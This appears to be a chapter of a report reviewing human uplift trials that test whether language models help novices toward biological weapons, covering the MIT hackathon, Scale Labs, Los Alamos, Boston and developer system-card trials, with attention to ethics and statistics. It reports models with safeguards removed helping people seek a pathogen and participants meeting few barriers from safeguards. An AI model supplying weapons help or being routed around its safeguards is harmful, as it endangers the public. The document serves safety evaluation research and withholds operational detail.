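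### Seventeen people and two versions of a model

Later that year, some of the same researchers held a hackathon, an event at which people work intensively on one problem. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) report in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that 17 people took part for one to three hours. The team recruited them through professional networks around Boston. Participants ranged from people with no biology background to graduate students in synthetic biology, but none specialised in virology.

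The participants had to find out whether they could obtain a virus that had killed many people. They typed their requests into the ordinary version of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released, and into a version with its safeguards removed.

The team told participants to pose as terrorists and make their intentions obvious. The models of 2023 refused blatantly dangerous requests but not every disguised one. Making the intent obvious was meant to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, which would refuse both. Only 11 of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely.

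The ordinary version almost always refused to help, while the altered version nearly always tried to. No participant found everything needed to obtain the virus, although one came very close. Gopal and colleagues print some of the exchanges, selected to avoid spreading dangerous information, but give no refusal rates, which would have been safer and more informative.

The team also chose a virus that it thought unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today, because making a more dangerous one easier to obtain would have been "recklessly irresponsible". It withheld the full conversation logs, hid the key steps in a diagram of the results, and offered to consider requests for more logs case by case. Keeping the logs private also protected the participants from suspicion.

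MIT's institutional review board ruled the study exempt. The paper does not give the category, but a session of one to three hours with adult volunteers could fit the Common Rule's exemption for benign behavioural interventions. If MIT used that exemption, nobody on the board had to consider whether these 17 people should learn the material, and the researchers made that judgement themselves. The paper mentions no background checks, although some participants had laboratory training that could have helped them use what they found.

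### The missing control group

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn criticized both exercises in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay about the evidence on biological risk cited in a policy paper on releasing powerful models. The blogger argues that, apart from statements by AI companies, this evidence consisted of one experiment without a control group, the MIT class, and describes the more recent hackathon study as more advocacy than science.

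According to the essay, showing that a model adds to the danger requires showing that it provides something people can't easily get elsewhere and that a lack of information is a serious obstacle to building a weapon. Neither exercise tested either condition. Neither had a control group, so they could hardly have produced a reassuring result, because any competent chatbot can repeat some published biology.

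Gopal and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They argued that a model helps people understand a complex subject and judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. They did not claim that the information was unavailable elsewhere. Their argument is plausible, and researchers can test the first part by comparing people who have a model with people who don't.

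One of the hackathon's researchers conceded in the online debate that a group limited to a search engine would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had discussed including one but decided against it. The researcher also agreed that the study did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk, but maintained that future models would.

The concession was right, because comparing two versions of a model measures the effect of the safeguards rather than uplift. That effect still matters to a company deciding whether to release a model's weights. Dividing the same 17 people into two groups would not have helped much, since groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. The team also considered adding a control group after publication, which was still possible because the paper had left out most of the details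 that would have given participants the answers.

### Novices with several models against novices with the internet

The 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had the control group that critics had wanted. Scale Labs, part of the AI data company Scale AI, ran it with researchers from Oxford, Berkeley and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where several of the hackathon's researchers worked.

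The analysis covered 57 participants, 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds and 10 from other fields, mostly the humanities and social sciences. The AI group could use several leading models, and the control group had only internet search. Participants worked through eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions to programming. They had up to 90 minutes for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Every 30 minutes, they submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it.

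The control group answered about 5 per cent of the questions correctly and the AI group just over 17 per cent, a ratio of about 3.5. The study describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' right answers per wrong answer. At 5 per cent accuracy there is one right answer for every 19 wrong ones, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 per cent. By either measure the benefit was large, and much clearer than in the RAND and GPT-4 studies.

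Experts who had only the internet had also taken four of the sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the novices with AI scored 28 per cent, the experts 22 per cent and the control group 5 per cent. On human pathogens, the scores were 41, 31 and 10 per cent, in the same order. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 33 per cent to the AI group's 25. The questions were so hard that even the experts got most of them wrong, so outscoring them did not make the novices experts.

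The study was smaller than its number of questions suggests. Ten people answered the six sets of shorter questions, which contained 206 questions. One or two people attempted each question, and the ten answered an average of at least 39 each. The results measure how those ten people did fairly precisely, but they are much weaker evidence of how other novices would do. Scale Labs adds that some participants had experience evaluating AI models or writing prompts, which may have helped them get more from the models than other novices would.

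Some of the question sets also posed little danger. One tested general research skills, such as reading figures and searching databases, and another covered difficult questions from many fields. The overall figure therefore combines uplift in sensitive biology with uplift in answering hard questions generally. But AI helped at least as much on the virology and human pathogen questions as it did overall, so the less dangerous sets do not explain the result.

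### The ethics record

The paper's ethics appendix is short. The researchers told participants to leave personal information out of their notes and had them agree to keep the questions confidential. The appendix does not mention an ethics board, background checks, support for participants or the removal of especially sensitive questions. The university partners may well have required a review. A 13-hour task would be too long for the exemption that may have covered the hackathon.

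The study relied on participants' honesty. They timed themselves, paused the clock for breaks and kept notes in Google Docs, which they uploaded at the end. The researchers' system logged the AI group's queries automatically, except for those made with one research tool, whose reports participants had to export themselves. Researchers can use logs afterwards to see who asked for what, but logs protect the public during a session only if someone reads them in time. The appendix does not say whether participants had to delete their original notes. OpenAI, which supervised its sessions at a secure site, had much better control over what people took home.

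In 2026 the researchers published more carefully than researchers had in 2023, releasing combined results and leaving out operational details. They argued that hiding evidence of what novices can now do would make it harder for governments and developers to respond. Scale Labs also presents the fully digital design as a safeguard, because participants would still have had to turn what they learned into physical action.

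### A right answer is not a usable plan

As in the GPT-4 study, asking separate questions avoided producing a complete attack plan and made grading easier. If one question proves too dangerous, researchers can drop it and keep the rest, whereas a plan with a missing section is hard to score. They can also reuse experts' earlier scores instead of showing the questions to new experts, if the questions have stayed confidential.

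A leak would endanger the public. It would also spoil the test, because developers might train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

The hackathon shows how much results can depend on whether researchers or participants choose the questions. When participants failed to find a key piece of information, Gopal and colleagues asked the altered model for it themselves, and found each time that the model could provide it. The participants had not known what to ask for. If the researchers had given them set questions, they would not have had that problem, and the study would have overestimated how far they could get on their own.

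A novice also has to know which answers to trust, and participants in the 2026 study were overconfident. When people in the AI group said they were 100 per cent sure, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent in the control group. Someone following a long plan would struggle if about half of the answers they were certain about were wrong.

The longest task came closest to connected work, because participants had to complete six parts in sequence. The AI group scored 53 per cent and the control group 58 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI may help less when the steps depend on each other, but the researchers had also given both groups the key scientific paper, which probably reduced the value of AI, and some models refused to help. The researchers also left part of the final question out of the participants' instructions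 and had to adjust the scoring. The result is too uncertain to show that AI can't help with connected work.

Some of the AI group's success may have come from copying, since about 80 per cent of its members asked for direct answers at some point. On most sets, the best model working alone scored higher than the people using it. In molecular biology, for instance, it scored 49 per cent and the novices with AI scored 25. For such sets, a developer could test the model alone first, without exposing anyone to dangerous material. A human study is easier to justify when researchers want to learn something they cannot learn from the model's score, such as whether people know what to ask.

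### What a review board should assume about exposure

According to the study, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Scale Labs similarly reports that nearly 90 per cent indicated "no meaningful barriers".

The evidence for this figure is weaker than it sounds, because the figure counts everyone whose written comments about their work gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. After each task, participants answered standard questions about when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but none specifically about safeguards. A participant who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty.

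The categories also seem unreliable. The same analysis recorded model refusals for 25 per cent of the AI group and 22 per cent of the control group, which was not supposed to use a model. The 89.6 per cent figure matches 69 out of 77, but the analysis covered only 57 people, so it probably counted some people more than once.

Safeguards also had little to block in the harmless sets. When the researchers gave the longest task to four models without human users, two refused most or all of the requests. Some models' safeguards therefore did respond to the most sensitive work, and the 89.6 per cent figure does not measure how often safeguards fail on weapons questions.

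Even so, the finding should stop review boards from assuming that safeguards will keep dangerous material from participants. A board can see that it can't rely on safeguards without knowing exactly how often they fail. If it wrongly assumes that they will work, people may receive dangerous material without adequate vetting or secure storage. That is usually much worse than the unnecessary precautions a team would take if the board wrongly assumed that safeguards would fail.

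A board could ask a vetted specialist to try the proposed tasks on the model before recruitment begins. The specialist would record what kind of help the model gave, and the board could set the security rules to match. This exposes one trusted person to the model's answers instead of dozens of strangers. The test should use the same version of the model as the study.

The finding means that the GPT-4 study's argument about web searches also applies to public AI models, because participants could get much the same answers at home. But most participants would never have spent hours asking about pathogens if nobody had paid them.

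Researchers can limit what participants learn by not telling them which answers were right. Novices in the 2026 study often couldn't tell their good answers from their bad ones, and returning marked answers would have removed that uncertainty. The consent form can explain beforehand why participants will not see their results, which they might reasonably expect to see in an ordinary educational study.

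Scale Labs suggests responding to weak safeguards by having models give plausible but wrong answers to high-risk questions, since refusals are easy to recognise and work around. The wrong answers might mislead an attacker, and study participants would leave with fewer correct ones. But they could also mislead a scientist with a legitimate reason to ask, perhaps while handling something hazardous. If researchers tested such a model on people, the review board would have to treat the false answers as deception and consider what to tell participants afterwards, because correcting the errors would give them the information the model had withheld.

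## Laboratory trials that use harmless tasks in place of weapons work

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices got far more answers right with AI, but it included no laboratory work. Two other teams tested novices in a laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten volunteers, and the research non-profit Active Site ran a trial near Boston with 153. Both used harmless tasks, so their results apply to weapons work only to the extent that those tasks resemble it.

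### Choosing a harmless substitute

Researchers can lock away a written attack plan, but a beginner who made a living pathogen could become infected before anyone noticed and then infect people outside the study. Participants can accept risks to themselves, but not on behalf of others. The group that reviewed the proposed Zika trial wanted the risk to outsiders to be near zero, and nobody could promise that if untrained people were handling a dangerous organism.

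The danger would also grow with the effect the researchers were trying to measure. If the AI system helped, more participants would succeed, and each of them would have made a pathogen and learned how to make another. An IRB has to keep risks as low as a sound design allows, so it could hardly approve a trial with real pathogens when a harmless task would answer much of the same question. Weapons laws also give researchers reason to use harmless tasks.

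The Los Alamos paper *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* lists five qualities of a good proxy task. Most importantly, the task should be safe even when people get it wrong. A task is unsuitable if a beginner could make something hazardous by mistakenly mixing two harmless ingredients. It should also be so hard that hardly anyone can finish it without AI, so that AI has room to help. The skills and equipment it requires should match those of a particular kind of attacker, such as a loner with little money. It should have parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that researchers can see where AI helps. Finally, success should depend on a measurement rather than an observer's opinion. This is a great advantage over attack plans, which only judges can score.

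These qualities conflict. The safest tasks are often the least like weapons work, and a task split into separate parts doesn't test whether people can combine them. It is hard to set the right difficulty, because a team learns how hard a task is for novices only by watching novices try it. The Los Alamos researchers suggest making an easy task harder by cutting the time, leaving out supplies or mislabelling samples. A time limit is reasonable, but an AI system that helps someone spot a wrong label may not help with anything an attacker would find difficult.

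### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos volunteers were employees with no laboratory experience. Each tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the other five had only the internet. The laboratory's review board for research on people approved the study, and the volunteers gave written consent and completed the training required to enter the laboratory. They worked separately for about three days while staff watched them for safety, and anyone who failed could try again.

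On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT finished the procedure, compared with one without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. But the researchers had defined success as detecting the protein in the final sample, which their results table records for only three people with ChatGPT and two without. If ChatGPT made no difference, its users would still come out ahead half the time by chance.

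Help from the staff makes the comparison even harder to interpret. When volunteers got stuck, an expert gave them a hint, which in the AI group could mean help wording a question to ChatGPT. Four people in the control group failed their first attempt, compared with two in the AI group, so the control group probably received more hints, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The researchers prefer close observation to significance tests, so the pilot's small size didn't trouble them. They think people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success in a laboratory is too hard to measure. Random assignment is the usual way to handle such differences between people, but it works well only with large groups, and large laboratory studies are slow and expensive.

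The researchers also observed problems that pass rates don't measure. In an early version of the study, volunteers could talk to ChatGPT and show it their work through a camera, but they generally found this distracting and went back to text. The system's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. ChatGPT o1 seemed to avoid that mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A developer could use these observations to make a model more helpful to students or less helpful to an attacker.

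Observations of where AI helped the volunteers may also stay useful for longer than their scores. The scores with ChatGPT o1 are weak evidence about its successors, but a developer can check whether any later model gives correct instructions for real equipment. The researchers therefore recommend running a few large human studies, identifying exactly where AI helps, and turning those findings into tests that need no participants.

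Even a study that relies on observation needs enough participants. The researchers suggest basing the size of the AI group on how persistent the imagined attacker is. If he has a 1 per cent chance of giving up after a failure, they would start with about 100 people to detect help that works about once in 100 attempts. But there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 100 would succeed with such help. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 300 people.

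### Eight weeks in a Boston laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, enrolled in a programme of 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

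The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic code. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, and had to choose supplies from a list that included things they didn't need.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the virus is safer to study because it cannot multiply on its own, and is easier to make than some viruses that cause disease. Hong and colleagues also kept the tasks biologically separate, so that finishing all five would not give anyone the parts of a dangerous organism. Gryphon Scientific had divided its written questions between different agents for the same reason.

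Participants gave written consent before the study began. They were paid by the hour and could leave without penalty, keeping the pay they had earned. Those who completed the protocol also received a bonus, which people who left early presumably lost. In an attack-planning study, a bonus like that could pressure a distressed person into reading more dangerous material. In this study, it mostly rewarded people for continuing through eight weeks of failed experiments, which seems fair. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 12 from the control group and 13 from the AI group, so withdrawals probably didn't distort the comparison.

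All participants completed safety training online and in person before starting. Trained safety officers watched them throughout, but left them to work out the science for themselves. Advarra, a company that reviews research for other organisations, acted as the IRB, and a biosafety committee also approved the trial.

The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous conversations. Hong and colleagues don't describe any change to the models' training, so the models could still have refused some requests. The published entry rules include no background check, which is reasonable for the tasks themselves because universities teach the same skills to undergraduates. But participants could have asked an unfiltered model about something else. The team logged participants' computer use, but a team that lends people unfiltered models should also vet participants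 or have someone read their conversations live, even if the task is harmless.

An advisory board of ten experts commented on the design, weighed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on the board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, but their seats gave them a say in whether the results were published. The team had at least registered its main outcome publicly in advance.

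### A sequence that almost nobody completed

The table shows the percentage of each group that succeeded.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes | 78 | 82 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55 | 69 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18 | 16 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12 | 18 |
| Measuring RNA | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

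Hong and colleagues expected 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the sequence. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The Boston sequence was so hard that almost everyone failed with or without AI, whereas the Los Alamos task was too easy for AI to help much.

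After the sessions ended, the team also lowered one threshold for success, the amount of virus participants had to produce, to a fifth of the original figure because it had given them too little material. It made the change before the analysts knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour one group.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that the effect is positive. The upper limit is the most useful of these numbers because it suggests that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more successful. But the team chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the registered analysis.

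As with OpenAI's five written tasks, modest gains on separate tasks can combine into a larger one. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. But the estimated gain for the core sequence, from the same statistical model, was only 1.32 times, probably in part because the AI group did no better at assembling DNA.

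People with AI tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of people with AI passed than of people without it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average.

Some participants may have got less from the models than they could have. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. But the people who used the models most were not significantly better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

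### From the harmless task to a weapon

Writing for the AI-testing organisation METR (2026), a co-author of the Boston trial acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real effect. This depends on how work in a supervised laboratory differs from an attacker's.

Many of the skills probably carry over to weapons work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If that is right, the most worrying figure from Boston may be the 55 per cent of the control group who learned to grow cells without any AI. AI can't add much to a skill that people already learn from videos. Fewer videos teach weapons work, so AI might add more there, in which case the harmless task would understate uplift. Models may also be less helpful with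 rare procedures than with common ones, which would make the trial overstate it. Since both groups found YouTube so useful, the shortage of videos probably matters more, and the trial probably understates uplift on this point.

Supervision keeps a beginner's mistake from becoming an accident, whereas an unsupervised attacker might injure himself or lose months of work. If AI would have warned him about the mistake, supervision makes uplift look smaller by hiding that benefit. If AI would have caused the mistake, as it might with the imaginary red buttons, supervision makes uplift look larger by protecting the AI group from bad advice. The Boston materials were too mild for most mistakes to be dangerous, so that trial can't show which effect is stronger. At Los Alamos, the experts' hints probably made uplift look smaller.

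Both teams also supplied a working laboratory, which makes the absolute gain from AI look larger. Suppose AI raises the success rate of novices with a laboratory from 10 to 14 per cent, but only one novice in ten could equip one. Across all novices, the gain shrinks from four percentage points to 0.4, although the success rate with AI is still 1.4 times the rate without it. The measured ratio might be too low if AI also helps people set up a laboratory, a step Hong and colleagues left out of their trial, or too high if models make more mistakes with improvised equipment than with standard machines.

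Participants in both trials had nothing to hide, but an attacker who fears that the company is reading his conversations may ask fewer questions, or disguise them and get vaguer answers. The trials therefore overstate the uplift he would get, unless he runs a model on his own computer. Secrecy could also make AI more valuable to an attacker, because he can't safely ask a teacher or a colleague. The Boston team already imitated that isolation by blocking email and messaging and letting participants read online forums but not post on them.

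The effect of refusals is easier to judge. A model has little reason to refuse a question about a harmless virus, and the Boston team had also switched off the filters. The result therefore overstates what an attacker would get from a public product with effective safeguards, but not from a model without any. Leaving the filters on would not have solved this, because the harmless tasks would rarely have triggered them. Developers have to measure how often their safeguards block dangerous requests in a separate test, which doesn't require novices.

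Nobody can add up these errors, because their sizes are unknown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports an attempt to link the trial to real risk by asking forecasters, who predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Risk might rise by less than the uplift because accidents and skilled people can cause outbreaks too. But the forecast is only a judgement, and forecasters had greatly overestimated how many people would complete the core sequence.

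### No published trial with 2026 models

As of late November, no independent team appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used models released in 2026. The Boston result applies to models from mid-2025, and there is some evidence that a repeat with newer models would turn out differently.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the Boston trial. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in that group as requesting the right DNA pieces, but only 12 assembled them correctly. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate at the practical step could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more capable than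 the others, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone to that rate. Even so, the models' errors probably explain some of the failures that had looked like a lack of practical skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Their test applies a failure seen in a human study to later models, which is close to what the Los Alamos researchers recommended. The improvement is a good reason to repeat the trial, but it doesn't show what novices would do with the better advice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, doesn't show this either, because its 100 tasks test how well AI agents interpret experimental data, without a novice doing the work.

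Running human trials fast enough to keep up with new models is difficult. According to METR, the Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared while the sessions were running. The co-author thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, and proposes running trials about twice a year to check the cheaper model tests that developers use in between. This would work only for models that a company can still restrict after release, because if a trial revealed a danger, the company could not take back weights that people had already downloaded.

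*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the recent trials, proposes a different experiment in which a novice would design the work with AI, and trained staff or robots in a remote laboratory would carry it out. This would largely remove the practical obstacles that novices faced in Boston, and novices would no longer handle biological materials. Any physical risk would pass to the laboratory staff, so the task would still need to be harmless. The staff would also need to know that a novice had designed the work and have the right to refuse it.

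## Trials run for AI developers and the details they withhold

The Boston team published its methods in full, but AI developers usually describe their own trials in a page or two of a system card, the document in which a company reports its tests of a new model. Some of these trials ask participants for a complete attack plan, as RAND did, and the results influence how the company releases the model.

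### Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4

In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic reported a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had "basic internet resources". The other participants also had Claude, with its research tools available and its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply workers to AI developers. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

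The control group averaged 25 per cent. People with Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent and people with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, which Anthropic reports as uplift ratios of 1.70 and 2.53. All participants made critical errors.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant added risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 scored below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to that limit to rule out a dangerous level of help for people with basic technical training. Outside specialists had also found that the model gave better answers than its predecessor on parts of the task. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, and Sonnet 4 with its standard ones.

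The decision was sensible, but the trial could not have reached the upper threshold. With the control group at 25 per cent, a perfect score in the AI group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also unreachable if it means a gap of 80 percentage points. Both thresholds could be reached only if the control group scored 20 per cent or less.

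The lower limit of 2.8 was reachable, but the result depended heavily on a few people. Anthropic describes "groups of 8–10 participants". If the control group had averaged 20 per cent instead of 25, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 3.15, above the limit. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points for both averages but does not explain what it means. If it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. If it is a standard error, the interval runs from below 1 to above 7. In either case, the trial could not show that the true ratio was under 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to rely on the passing result.

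Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts this trial with RAND's null result and attributes the difference to better models. That is probably part of the explanation, but the results would probably have differed even if the models had known the same amount, because many of RAND's cells struggled with refusals, while Anthropic's participants used a model without safeguards.

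Anthropic also describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology procedures with or without Claude. The pilot showed no evidence of uplift, and everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical know-how may be less of a barrier than many people think. However, the procedures were easy, and novices in the later Boston trial often failed at harder ones.

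### Newer tests without a control group

Few developers appear to have reported such trials for their 2025 models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven companies, lists a trial by Anthropic and none by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The comparison seems to cover only recent models, since OpenAI and Meta had both reported human trials in 2024. A company that kept its trial secret would also be listed as having none.

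Anthropic continued to run trials for some later models. *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), describes a virology trial in which people helped by that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people helped by the earlier Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People helped by the still older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, one fewer than with Opus 4.6. Unless Opus 4.6 was really less helpful than Opus 4.5, a difference of one failure may be noise.

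Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and the looser set is for vetted users. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods, but its account of its tests with people gives no score comparing those who had the model with those who did not. It says it may skip such trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the result is unlikely to change its assessment. It does not say whether it skipped them for this model, which it describes as an advance in several fields.

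A better reason not to repeat the Opus 4 trial is that Anthropic already assumes its strongest models can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it applies safeguards to match. Another trial with novices would expose more people to dangerous material without changing the decision to apply those safeguards.

A trial could still have informed a separate decision about whether the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that it cannot. Part of the evidence came from specialists who developed attack scenarios with a version of the model without safeguards, then rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave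 it 0. With so few raters and so much disagreement, the choice of specialists could easily affect the conclusion.

Anthropic also used a harmless planning task. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams that included a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher than the three teams of generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The company that ran the exercise concluded that generalists with the model can largely make up for their lack of specialist knowledge, and Anthropic agreed.

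This design protected participants and the public well, because a plan to defend a crop is of little use to an attacker. But it produced weak evidence. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, a result like that would occur by chance one time in ten. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Seven of nine participants said they could not have finished without the model, but people are poor judges of what they could have done without help.

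Amazon's trial with 527 people included a control group. Gupta and colleagues report that after the model exceeded the threshold for radiological weapons, Amazon trained it on examples aimed at the problem, updated its content filters and tested it again. The revised model no longer exceeded the threshold. Gupta and colleagues do not say whether the second test involved new participants or how many, so readers cannot tell whether it was as sensitive as the first.

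### What the Opus 4 card leaves out

The table compares what Anthropic published about the Opus 4 trial with what an attacker could gain from the rest.

| Detail | What Anthropic published | Would more detail help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review and consent | Nothing | No |
| Support for distressed participants | Nothing | No |
| Screening | The names of the two companies that supplied participants | Only if it revealed how to pass the checks |
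| Participants' education and experience | They were novices | No |
| Exact group sizes and withdrawals | 8–10 people in a group | No |
| Control group's use of AI | "Basic internet resources" | No |
| Meaning of the margins of error | Nothing | No |
| Participants' errors | A chart of critical failures | Yes, if it described them |
| Grading rubric | A one-line description | Yes |
| Plans and conversations | Nothing | Yes |

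Anthropic may have arranged an ethics review and vetted participants carefully. It wrote in 2025 that it is important to give "trusted parties" access to a model without safeguards in limited cases like this, because otherwise nobody can measure the model's full abilities. It did not explain how it decided that the participants could be trusted. OpenAI had published its screening measures for the GPT-4 study more than a year earlier, with no obvious harm.

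Anthropic states in its September 2026 card that the platforms supplying its crowd workers must pay fairly and follow its wellness standards. Those standards may also cover people hired for planning trials, but they would not necessarily cover Anthropic's own staff. The same card describes how in-house science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm, and Anthropic does not mention an ethics review for this work either.

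### Withholding details and checking results

Developers have good reason to keep some of this material secret. A grading rubric in effect describes a correct answer, so an attacker could learn from it even if no plans were published. A description of participants' critical errors would show which mistakes to avoid, and scores for each step would show where an AI model is most useful.

A company that runs its own trial chooses the task and the threshold, pays the graders, and then decides whether to release its product. It can earn money sooner if the result is reassuring. Outsiders who cannot see the method have to trust the company, much as they had to trust Livermore's judgment of its secret bomb design.

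Outsiders can sometimes find a mistake without seeing the dangerous details. Dividing 100 by 25 is enough to show that the upper threshold for Opus 4 was out of reach. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the scores and thresholds that make this check possible. It acknowledges withholding some other thresholds and results because they are sensitive, so readers cannot check whether those thresholds were reachable.

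How researchers score a study affects how much they can publish. Amazon's graders used their own expertise to judge each part of a plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Their instructions contained no correct answers, so Gupta and colleagues could print long extracts. Deloitte's rubric assessed key steps in acquiring a weapon, which probably made the grading more consistent but also made the rubric too dangerous to publish. Amazon's approach needs more graders because personal judgements vary, so the company had four to six experts mark each plan.

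Papers can also disclose too much, though. Gupta and colleagues named the agent in each scenario and described the imaginary attacker's budget and target. Readers do not need those facts to check the statistics, and the team could have shared them only with vetted reviewers.

A company therefore needs separate justifications for keeping its methods secret and for keeping its treatment of participants secret. It can reasonably refuse to publish its rubric, but naming the ethics board or briefly describing how participants gave consent seems unlikely to endanger the public.

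### What 16 practitioners reported

Paskov and colleagues, who work at RAND and several universities, interviewed 16 practitioners to find out what published accounts leave out. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of them on worst-case misuse. Nine of the 16 had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published.

The true share of unpublished studies is probably higher than three in 16, because people bound by confidentiality agreements were presumably the least able to take part. The team approached 53 people, and only one of those who agreed to talk worked for an AI company, despite several attempts to recruit more.

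One practitioner complained that system cards often leave out what participants had to do. Readers may not learn whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked on an intensive plan. Another practitioner said that researchers can negotiate contracts with developers that give them the right to publish. Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on bargaining power, and a small research group that needs a company's unreleased model has little.

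The interviewers report in their ethics statement that RAND's review board exempted the project, that the 16 professionals they interviewed about their work gave informed consent and could withdraw without penalty, and that the team deleted the recordings after transcribing them. Anthropic's and Amazon's documents give less detail about how the people who planned attacks in their trials were protected.

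#### Control groups that use AI

One practitioner expected cheating to be much more common in uplift studies than in drug trials, because participants can open a chatbot in another window. Patients in a drug trial's control group usually cannot obtain the new drug.

Besides the usual monitoring, interviewees proposed an amnesty after the study. Participants could admit to using AI without losing their pay, and the researchers could then exclude the affected data. The amnesty would work best if the researchers announced it only at the end, because people who expect forgiveness have less reason to follow the rules.

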